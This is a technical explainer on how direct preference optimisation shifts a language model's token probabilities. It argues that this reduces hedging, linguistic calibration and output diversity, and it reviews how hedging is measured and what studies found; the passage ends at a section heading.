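# Why language models lose hedging and rare tokens during direct preference optimisation

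## How direct preference optimisation changes a model's word probabilities

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one answer as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and measures the change against the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate model to score answers and then train the language model towards high scores.

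After preference training, a language model often uses fewer phrases of doubt, such as "perhaps" or "I'm not sure", and assigns even less probability to words that were already unlikely. Both are changes in word probabilities, so to explain them we first need to know how the model computes those probabilities.

### From logits to the probability of an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. *Ministral 3* (2026), the report on a family of small models from the company Mistral AI, gives a vocabulary of about 131,000 of them. At each position in an answer the model computes a score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

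$$\pi(v \mid x, y_{<l}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<l}$ is the part of the answer already written, and $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. Because the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, the probabilities add up to one, and a token can lose probability even if its logit doesn't change. Suppose an answer can open with only three tokens, "It's", "I'm" and "Perhaps", with logits of 3, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. If training raises only the logit of "It's", from 3 to 4, the probabilities become 94%, 5% and under 2%, so "Perhaps" loses more than half its probability.

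The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_l \log \pi(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})$$

DPO uses the total log-probability of each response, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" contributes a few terms to a sum that may have hundreds.

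### Supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs

Before DPO, developers usually run supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to make good answers to a set of prompts more probable. The loss is the negative of the sum above. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analysed how a single training step changes a model's predictions. The derivative of the fine-tuning loss with respect to the logits is the model's current distribution minus the target distribution. If the logits at one position were adjusted directly, a step would therefore raise the logit of the token in the example and lower the logit of every other token in proportion to its current probability. In a real model, the same weights produce the logits in every context, so a step on one prompt also shifts predictions on similar prompts.

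Fine-tuning on good answers gives no information about which of two acceptable answers people prefer. Preference pairs add this information, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser"). In the original recipe, the fine-tuned model writes both answers and people pick one, but recent practice can differ. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model family from Swiss public institutions. For the larger of its two models, the answers came from 24 models with between 0.5 and 675 billion parameters. The preferences came from another language model, which scored each answer for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one.

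Answers are on-policy if they were sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy if they came from people or other models. Ren and Sutherland point out that off-policy answers are more likely to have low probability under the model being trained.

To turn choices into something a model can learn from, DPO borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the two rewards:

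$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the better answer 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt changes nothing. The derivation of DPO depends on that property.

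### The KL-regularised objective

RLHF fits a reward model to the choices, and then trains the language model $\pi_\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the coefficient beta ($\beta$) sets its strength. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and because without it the language model may produce only a few high-reward answers.

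KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, and its value depends on the direction in which one takes it. The objective above contains the reverse KL, which averages over the trained model's outputs:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

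The forward KL averages over the reference model's outputs:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

If a reference model expresses doubt in 10% of its answers to a question and the trained model does so in 0.1%, the reverse KL is about 0.10 and the forward KL about 0.37, counting only whether an answer expresses doubt. The reverse KL gives little weight to an output that the trained model has almost stopped producing, which affects how much protection the penalty can offer.

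### The ideal solution

The objective has an exact solution if the model can represent any distribution whatever. Dividing it by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right]$$

Now define a new distribution, the ideal policy ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a model seen as a distribution over outputs):

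$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So the best possible model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by $Z(x)$.

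Under this formula, if a hedged answer and an otherwise identical unhedged one earn the same reward, the ideal policy keeps exactly the ratio of their probabilities that the reference model had. Hedging disappears from the ideal policy only if it earns less reward.

Even a slight preference for flat wording in the data can nearly eliminate cautious wording from the model's output when the optimisation works as designed. If raters pick the flat version over the cautious one six times in ten, the odds of 6 to 4 correspond to a reward gap of $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41, under the Bradley-Terry model. The ideal policy then multiplies the original model's odds in favour of the flat version by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. The odds grow by a factor of 2.25 at a beta of 0.5 and by a factor of about 58 at 0.1. At 0.1, a model that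 originally chose the cautious version half the time would choose it less than 2% of the time.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because the sum runs over every possible answer. DPO gets round this by reading the ideal-policy formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

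The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the ideal policy, and asking for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, yields the DPO loss:

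$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Rafailov and colleagues call each of the two terms inside the sigmoid an implicit reward, written $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. DPO uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO keeps two models in memory at once, whereas classic RLHF keeps four.

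The equivalence between DPO and RLHF applies to their ideal solutions, but an actual training run uses only two answers per prompt and takes a limited number of steps. The loss on each pair depends only on the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards, so it stays the same if both answers become a thousand times less probable. It has no term for any other answer, so it doesn't determine which other answers gain the probability that these two lose.

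### What one update does

The direction of training follows from the gradient of the loss:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Each training step moves against the gradient, pushing the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down. Both pushes have the same weight, which is beta times the sigmoid of the rejected answer's implicit reward minus the chosen answer's. The trained model starts out identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the sigmoid equals one half. As the chosen answer's reward rises above the rejected answer's, the sigmoid shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

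Beta enters the weight twice, as a multiplier and inside the sigmoid, so a larger beta makes the weight higher at first but also makes it fall faster as the chosen answer gains log-probability on the rejected one, relative to the reference model. With a beta of 0.1, the weight starts at 0.05 and drops to 0.027 once that gain reaches 10 units. With a beta of 0.5, it starts at 0.25 and drops to 0.003 at the same point. Published values of beta are not always directly comparable, because some variants divide each log-probability by the length of the answer. Xu and colleagues used a beta of 25 in a length-normalised stage and 0.1 in a later one. For two answers of 250 tokens each, a beta of 25 with length normalisation is equivalent to 0.1 without it.

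When Rafailov and colleagues trained a model to raise the probability of preferred responses and lower that of rejected ones without the shrinking weight, the model degenerated, and some of its summaries just repeated the word "when".

Ren and Sutherland show that, at the level of tokens, the push on the chosen answer has the same form as a step of supervised fine-tuning, multiplied by the weight. The push on the rejected answer is the same step with its sign reversed, so it lowers the logit of each rejected token and raises the other logits in proportion to their current probability. The most likely alternative gains the most, and unlikely tokens can end up less probable than before. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

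DPO also does not distinguish the parts of an answer that caused its rejection from the rest. Xiao and colleagues raise this problem for reasoning, where one mistaken step leads DPO to penalise the correct steps too, and the same applies to wording. If a rejected answer opens with "Perhaps" and then gets a date wrong, the update lowers the probability of both "Perhaps" and the wrong date. Over many pairs, these effects should roughly cancel out, provided cautious openings are as common in chosen answers as in rejected ones.

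### Hedges, strengtheners and plain statements

Linguists divide the words that signal a speaker's certainty into two groups. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, apply the division to language models, with the capital of Mauritania as their example:

- A hedge marks the speaker as less than certain: "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott." Zhou and colleagues use the term "weakener".
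- A strengthener marks certainty: "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott."
- A plain statement has neither: "It's Nouakchott."

Studies draw the line between hedged and unhedged language in different places. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) sorts expressions into three strengths and puts "It is most likely" in the middle. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) groups "likely" and "generally" with plain statements, so some answers it counts as unhedged would count as hedged elsewhere.

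A hedge is different from the probability a model gives to an answer. The probability of the token "perhaps" is the chance that the model writes that word, not the chance that its answer is wrong. A model can give the name of a city 97% probability and still open with "I think", or give two cities similar probabilities and name one without hedging. Linguistic calibration is the match between how certain an answer sounds and how often it is right. It can deteriorate while the probabilities behind the answer stay as informative as before.

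Users usually have only the wording to help them judge whether to trust an answer. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of answers to hard questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on answers with strengtheners (expressions of certainty) nearly 90% of the time, and on plain statements nearly as often. When the answer was hedged, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. The sample was small and drawn from the United States, but Rathi and colleagues also found that bilingual speakers relied heavily on confident wording in English, French, German and Japanese. Removing a hedge therefore takes away a warning and leaves a plain statement that readers treat as an assurance.

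Whether losing hedges does harm depends on which answers carried them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a puzzle task with 210 participants. People accepted 78% of an AI partner's wrong moves when they saw only its default messages, but 36% when the messages described the chosen piece precisely and hedged moves that the experimenters knew to be wrong. Hedges placed according to the model's own stated uncertainty did not improve people's decisions. Sadi and colleagues counted hedges in the output of five open-weight models and found none in 75.3% of wrong answers. The hedges carried some information, since 64% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40% of unhedged ones. Neither study compared models before and after DPO, so the results don't show what training removed.

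DPO is still widely used in 2026, usually as one of several training stages. Xu and colleagues applied it after reinforcement learning to both sizes of Apertus 1.5. The Ministral 3 models finish their training with an online version, in which the model being trained writes both answers and a reward model ranks them. OpenAI also offers DPO to customers who want to fine-tune a model on their own preference pairs, as described in its developer guide, *Direct preference optimization*.

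The mathematics allows two explanations for the loss of hedging in such training. The people and models who rank answers may rank hedged ones lower, in which case even a perfect optimiser would remove hedges, and would remove nearly all of them at a low beta. Or the rankings may be neutral about hedging, and the updates may still lower the probability of hedges as a side effect, because they act on whole answers and on every token that shares the softmax.

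## What is lost, how it is measured and what has been observed

Studies measure different things when they test how preference training affects a model's caution. Some count the hedges in its answers, some prompt it for a confidence score, and others measure how spread out its next-token probabilities are. These measurements can move in opposite directions, so a fall in one does not show that another has fallen.

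### Four quantities that can change separately

The squeezing effect depends on the probability that the model gives a token at a particular point in an answer (its probability in context), not on how often the token occurs in a large body of text (its corpus frequency). A token with a low probability in context is contextually unlikely, and one with a low corpus frequency is corpus-rare. "May" is common in English, but a model gives it almost no probability after "The capital is", where a place name nearly always follows. "Nouakchott" is corpus-rare, yet it can be the most likely continuation of "The capital of Mauritania is".

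The hedge rate is how often the model writes hedges, either as the share of answers that contain one or as a number per 100 words. It depends on probabilities in context, added up over whole answers. If $H$ is a set of single-token hedges, the expected number of them in an answer is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_l \sum_{h \in H} \pi(h \mid x, y_{<l})\right]$$

A hedge can be unlikely at every position and still appear in most long answers. If a hedge has a 1% chance of appearing at each of 200 positions, the answer will contain two hedges on average.

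Many hedges consist of several tokens, and the probability of the whole phrase is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Suppose a model opens 10% of its answers with "I'm", follows that with "not" 20% of the time, and follows "I'm not" with "sure" 90% of the time. It then opens 1.8% of its answers with "I'm not sure". If training cuts the probability of "I'm" to 2% and leaves the other two probabilities unchanged, the hedge opens only 0.36% of answers. All three words are common in English, so a model can lose this hedge without losing any token that is rare in the corpus.

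Linguistic calibration depends on which answers a model hedges, so a model can hedge less often and still become better calibrated. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and hedges on 30 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Its hedged and unhedged answers are both wrong 40% of the time, so the hedges don't help a reader judge which answers are right. If the model still gets 60 right after training but hedges on only 5 right answers and 25 wrong ones, its hedge rate drops from 50% to 30%. However, 83% of its hedged answers are now wrong, compared with 21% of its unhedged ones.

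Zhou and colleagues found that an AI agent's misplaced confidence harmed users' decisions for longer than its misplaced caution. In a trivia game of 50 rounds, participants decided whether to rely on the agent's answer and learned after each round whether it was right. When the agent used strengtheners only on right answers and hedges only on wrong ones, participants made the correct decision 97% of the time. In a second version, the agent gave five wrong answers with strengtheners during the first 20 rounds. Participants averaged 76% in the miscalibrated rounds and 86% in the later ones, although the agent's wording was reliable again by then. In a third version, the agent hedged on five right answers instead. Accuracy at first fell to 66%, but then recovered to 98%.

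To calculate linguistic calibration, researchers first have to decide how certain a statement sounds. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the probability that readers would give to the statement being correct. Readers disagree about phrases such as "probably", so the paper represents each statement by a distribution, whose mean is the average reading and whose concentration shows how far readers agree. The calibration error is the gap between the perceived probability and the share of answers that are correct. If readers think a group of answers is 70% likely to be right and only half of them are, the error for that group is 20 percentage points. Yeh and colleagues rate whole statements because several cues often occur together, as in "I'm fairly sure it might be", and scoring each word separately would not capture how the cues combine.

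Wording can also be compared with the model's own confidence, whether or not the answer is correct. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, estimated that confidence by sampling more answers to the same question and checking how many contradicted each sentence. They tested 13 models on 11 datasets and found that the confidence behind a given hedge shifted from one task to another. For OpenAI's GPT-5, predicting confidence from the hedge gave an average error of 0.11 within a dataset and 0.26 across datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the apparent consistency in how models ranked hedges came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For the open model Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings on different tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 once Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. Whether a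 sentence hedges at all is therefore more informative than which hedge it uses, so there is good reason to count hedges as a group. Because the confidence behind a hedge varies by task, before-and-after comparisons should use the same questions.

### Counting hedges

The usual way to measure hedging is with a lexicon, a list of words and phrases that a program searches for. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) published the full rules for the lexicon they used on models' explanations of their verdicts on personal dilemmas from Reddit. It has twelve hedge entries, including "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "probably" and any word that begins with "seem" or "appear". The program ignores case and matches whole words, so "maybe" does not also count as "may". It skips a match if a negation such as "not" or "no" is among the three words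 before it.

On ordinary questions and answers, these rules would make errors in both directions:

| Sentence | Hedges under the rules | Hedges a reader would find |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty took effect in May. | 1 | 0 |
| You may bring one guest. | 1 | 0 |
| I'm not sure, but it's Nouakchott. | 0 | 1 |
| I have no idea, maybe Nouakchott. | 0 | 2 |

In the last sentence, the negation filter, meant to remove phrases such as "not clearly", also removes a real hedge. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva list multi-word hedges and words with several senses among the method's limitations.

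Such errors do little harm if they affect both models equally, but they distort a comparison when training changes the subject matter or the phrasing. If DPO moves a model from "perhaps" to "I'm not entirely sure", the program reports a loss of hedging even though only the wording has changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's final score subtracts hedges from strengtheners, so it can rise when strengtheners become more common and no hedges are lost. A study of lost hedging therefore needs the two counts separately.

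Researchers also disagree about which words belong on the list. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva left out "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" after reading 200 occurrences and finding no true hedges. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to infer the best explanation of a set of facts, uses a much broader definition that counts words such as "approximately", "roughly", "often" and "typically" as uncertainty markers. "The drug typically takes roughly two weeks to work" contains two uncertainty markers by that definition, but no hedges by van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rules. The sentence may state exactly what doctors know. A model that dropped "typically" would become less accurate, which is a different fault from presenting a guess as fact.

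A lexicon also has to fit the models under study. Zhou and colleagues read through model output, wrote search patterns for the expressions they found and checked samples of 100 by hand. They repeated this six times, until accuracy passed 90%, and ended with 105 hedges and 76 strengtheners. They warn that other models may need a different list. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) builds a separate dictionary for each model, from phrases of one to three words that occur in at least 9 of 90 reasoning traces (the working that some models write out before answering). In a before-and-after comparison, this approach could exaggerate the loss. A hedge that fell from 15% of traces to 5% would drop out of the second dictionary and be counted as gone. A single lexicon built from both models' output avoids this.

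A language model can replace the lexicon. Liu and Cohan used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to extract the hedges from each sentence and compared its output with their own annotation of 300 samples. Of the markers it extracted, 97% were correct, and it missed none. A model can distinguish the month "May" from the verb "may" and recognise unlisted phrases, but its decisions are harder to inspect than a word list. Zhou and colleagues mention this drawback when they suggest a trained classifier for future work.

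### Scoring fixed text and sampling new text

Researchers can measure the probability of a hedge without sampling answers. They take two fixed sentences, such as "I think it's Nouakchott" and "It's Nouakchott", and sum the token log-probabilities of each under both the reference model and the trained one. If the plain sentence has become more probable relative to the hedged one, training has shifted the model away from that hedge towards the plain answer on that question. This method detects changes that are too small to see in samples. A hedge that falls from 0.1% of answers to 0.01% would appear about once in 1,000 samples before training and probably not at all afterwards, but the log-probabilities would show the tenfold drop exactly.

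However, fixed sentences cover only the wordings the researcher chose. A model might switch from "I think" to "as far as I know", and the scores would show only the drop in "I think". Sampling new answers captures any wording and shows what users read, but it is noisy. If 2% of 1,000 sampled answers contain a hedge, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 3%.

Sampling results also depend on the temperature, the number that the logits are divided by before the softmax. Values below 1 make the most likely tokens even more likely. Suppose a model at a temperature of 1 produces a hedged opening 20% of the time and a single plain opening otherwise. At 0.3, the value that Zhou and colleagues used, it produces the hedged opening only 1% of the time. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, it never does. A moderate change in probability can therefore make a hedge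 seem to disappear completely. Zhou and colleagues also tried the maximum temperature, and the models still wrote more strengtheners than hedges.

### Length and accuracy

Changes in answer length can distort measures of hedging. If training lengthens a model's answers from 20 words to 200 and each still contains one "I think", the rate falls from 5 hedges per 100 words to 0.5. The share of answers with a hedge can instead rise as answers get longer, because there are more places for one to occur. Reporting both figures, or comparing answers of similar length, removes most of the ambiguity.

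Comparisons of hedge rates also need to control for accuracy, because a model that learns to answer more questions correctly should hedge less. The informative comparison uses only questions that both the earlier and later models get wrong. If the earlier model hedged on them and the later one does not, readers have lost a warning they needed. Comparing all of each model's wrong answers is less reliable, since the questions that remain wrong after training are probably harder.

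### Hedges and strengtheners before and after RLHF

Zhou and colleagues counted hedges across training stages in models available in 2023. They used 284 exam-style multiple-choice questions and 49 prompts, most of which asked the model to express its certainty, explain its reasoning or do both. When given only the question, models used a hedge or a strengthener in at most 5% of answers. Explicit requests for certainty raised this to 65%.

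Across nine publicly deployed models, excluding the plain prompt, an average of 20% of answers contained strengtheners and 14% contained hedges. Six of the models wrote significantly more strengtheners than hedges, while two smaller models, Meta's LLaMA-2-7B and Anthropic's Claude-Instant, did the opposite. Answers with strengtheners were right more often (53%) than answers with hedges (32%), and random guessing would score 25%. This is still poor calibration, because answers that expressed certainty were wrong nearly half the time.

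To find where this pattern came from, Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3: the base model, which has learned only to continue text, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version with RLHF. They also compared LLaMA-2 base models with the chat versions, but the chat versions had gone through both later stages, so only the GPT-3 comparison separates the effect of RLHF from that of fine-tuning. The base and supervised fine-tuned models wrote more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF models did the opposite. Zhou and colleagues attribute the reversal to human raters' bias against uncertain wording.

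This study measured hedging itself, but it included no DPO model. Its results come mostly from prompts that asked models to express certainty, and base models do not follow such requests reliably. The main result concerns the balance between hedges and strengtheners, which could reverse because strengtheners become more common, even if hedges stay as common.

### Stated confidence before and after DPO

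Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, did include a DPO model, but they measured numerical confidence, not hedges. They compared an existing version of Llama 3 8B before and after proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm usually used in RLHF. They also compared Tulu 2 7B, an existing open model from the Allen Institute for AI, before and after DPO. Each model answered multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and then rated its confidence from 0 to 10.

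Before preference training, the ratings were spread over much of the scale. Afterwards, they were concentrated at the top in both the DPO and PPO pairs. DPO is the only training step between the two Tulu models, so it probably caused the change in that pair. In their own PPO runs on six datasets, Leng and colleagues found that accuracy generally improved but the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew. They trace the overconfidence to reward models that give higher scores to responses with high confidence ratings.

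Confidence ratings are an imperfect measure of hedging. The prompt requires the model to give a rating, whereas in ordinary conversation the model can leave a hedge out. It can also give a high rating and still write "I think". DPO probably shifts the confidence expressed in ratings and in hedging in the same direction, but Leng and colleagues did not count hedges, so their results cannot confirm this.

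### Entropy and the variety of answers

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, followed one model through all three stages. The series begins with the base model Mistral 7B, continues with a supervised fine-tuned version, and ends with Zephyr, which its developers trained with DPO on about 60,000 preference pairs. Liu gave each version 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and calculated the entropy of its next-token probabilities:

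$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v \mid x, y_{<l}) \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<l})$$

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token and rises as it spreads probability more evenly. Average entropy was 1.175 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) for the base model, 1.055 after fine-tuning and 0.776 after DPO. These values are equivalent to choosing among about 3.2, 2.9 and 2.2 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning reduced entropy by 10%, and DPO reduced the remainder by 26%.

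This is good evidence that DPO concentrated the model's probability on fewer tokens, but it does not show that hedges became less likely. If a model opens half its answers with "I think" and half with "It's", the entropy of that choice is 0.69 nats. If training makes it open with "I think" 95% of the time, the entropy falls to 0.20 while hedging nearly doubles. Liu's calculation also used only the ten most likely tokens at each position. That excludes a hedge with a probability of 0.01%, so the figures do not measure how much probability contextually unlikely tokens lost. And because each version was scored on its own greedy output, part of the decline may come from Zephyr writing more predictable text.

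Liu also measured the variety of complete answers. Each version of the model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 1, and a program grouped answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent characters. All ten answers fell into one cluster on 0% of questions for the base model, 1.5% after fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. Liu concludes that DPO is the main cause of this collapse, but the last two percentages represent only three and eight of the 200 questions. The average number of clusters per question fell from 9.28 to 8.63 with fine-tuning and to 8.01 with DPO, so the two stages contributed about equally on that measure.

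Such rates depend heavily on answer length and on how the answers are grouped. When Liu allowed Qwen3-14B, an open model, answers of 200 tokens instead of 40 on 50 questions, the share of questions whose answers formed a single cluster fell from 32% to 8%. On the full set of 790 questions, grouping answers by meaning instead of spelling raised that share from 40% to 79%. Neither grouping method is designed to detect hedges. Two long answers that differ only by an opening "I think" share most of their character pairs and would normally fall in the same cluster.

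Other model families show a different pattern. In Tulu 3, a later model in the Tulu series, the single-cluster rate was 0% for the base model and after fine-tuning, and 0.5% (one question in 200) after the last step. The average number of clusters fell from 9.46 to 9.02 with fine-tuning, then rose to 9.31. The last step combined DPO with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, so it is unclear from Liu's data which of the two restored some variety. Still, the results show that a training recipe that includes DPO need not make answers much more uniform.

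*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that diversity loss varied even within one model family, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3. It has a Think branch, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and an Instruct branch, which does not. Both go through fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Averaged over 15 tasks, fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity in the Think branch and 38% in the Instruct branch. DPO then removed more from Instruct than from Think, which had little left. On a few mathematics and coding tasks, DPO slightly increased diversity.

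Less variety is not always worse. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared four instruction-tuned models with people by calculating how similar two independent answers tend to be. On survey questions, three of the models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as much as people did. On programming problems, the range was 0.74 to 1.64 times, so some models produced more varied solutions than human programmers. A hedge rate also needs a standard of comparison. A model may hedge too much before DPO, so we can judge whether hedging less is a fault only by checking the model's accuracy.

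### Direct counts of hedges by training stage

The closest recent work to a direct count of lost hedging is *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026). It counts a set of uncertainty words in a model's answers to the 2024 problems of AIME, a US mathematics competition, and measures how each word's average number of uses per response changes after training. The paper covers two training methods, neither of which is DPO. GRPO compares several sampled answers to the same problem and reinforces the better ones, while SDPO trains a model on guidance that the model itself generates. The use of uncertainty words changed far more than the use of other words, and training could make them either more or less common.

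The paper infers that training acts selectively on expressions of uncertainty. That may be right, but any common group of words would tend to stand out when the change is measured in uses per response. A word used ten times per response can fall by five uses, whereas a word used once in a hundred responses, as most words in a large vocabulary are at most, can fall by no more than 0.01. Counts per response also rise and fall with the length of the reasoning. A stronger test would compare changes in uses per 100 words of text between the uncertainty words and other words of similar starting frequency.

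Other evidence suggests that training after the base stage can increase expressions of hesitation. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces the word "wait" through the checkpoints (saved versions) of one open model family. It cites an earlier finding that models trained on another model's reasoning use words such as "wait" far more often than models that go straight from the base stage to reinforcement learning. However, "wait" marks a change of direction in the reasoning and is not a hedge. A model can write it many times and still state its final answer without hedging.

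There is no known count of hedges at each training stage of Tulu or OLMo, and no known case of DPO increasing the hedge rate in final answers. Liu and Cohan say that the effect of different training stages on how models use hedges still needs study. The Allen Institute for AI has released the models needed for such a count, with versions of Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 from after fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning.

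## Preference data that penalises hedged answers

The simplest explanation for lost hedging is that the preference data penalises it. On this account, people and models that compare answers choose unhedged ones over hedged ones with the same content, so hedges are more common in the rejected answers of the training pairs than in the chosen ones. DPO then fits the pairs as designed and gives hedged answers a lower implicit reward. If this is right, the remedy is to change the data.

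### Hedges in human rankings

Zhou and colleagues looked for such a bias after they found that RLHF models wrote more strengtheners than hedges. They searched four datasets that the open-source project OpenAssistant had used to train a reward model. Two are from OpenAI, one with comparisons of web-researched answers and the other with comparisons of summaries. The third, from Anthropic, covers helpful and harmless assistant replies, and the fourth contains synthetic instruction pairs. The datasets and the reward model all date from 2023 or earlier.

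Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. They also preferred plain texts over texts with strengtheners by 9%. Training on these rankings could therefore teach a model to drop hedges, but it would not reward replacing plain statements with emphatic ones.

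These figures measure hedging directly, but in training data rather than in a model's output, and the difference is small. Among 10,000 pairs with these rates, 55 more rejected answers than chosen ones would contain a hedge (502 versus 447).

The reward model's scores were far more lopsided than the human rankings. Zhou and colleagues used it to score replies to "What is the capital of X?" that consisted only of an opening, such as "I think it's". The average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for strengtheners and -1.86 for hedges. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain openings and hedges means a plain opening would beat a hedge in 99.7% of comparisons. This is probably partly because the openings named no city, so the reward model was scoring fragments unlike the complete answers in its training data. Its scores also didn't match how people treat such wording,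 since participants relied on strengtheners and plain openings about equally, but the reward model scored strengtheners 3.2 points lower.

### How a small bias becomes a large change

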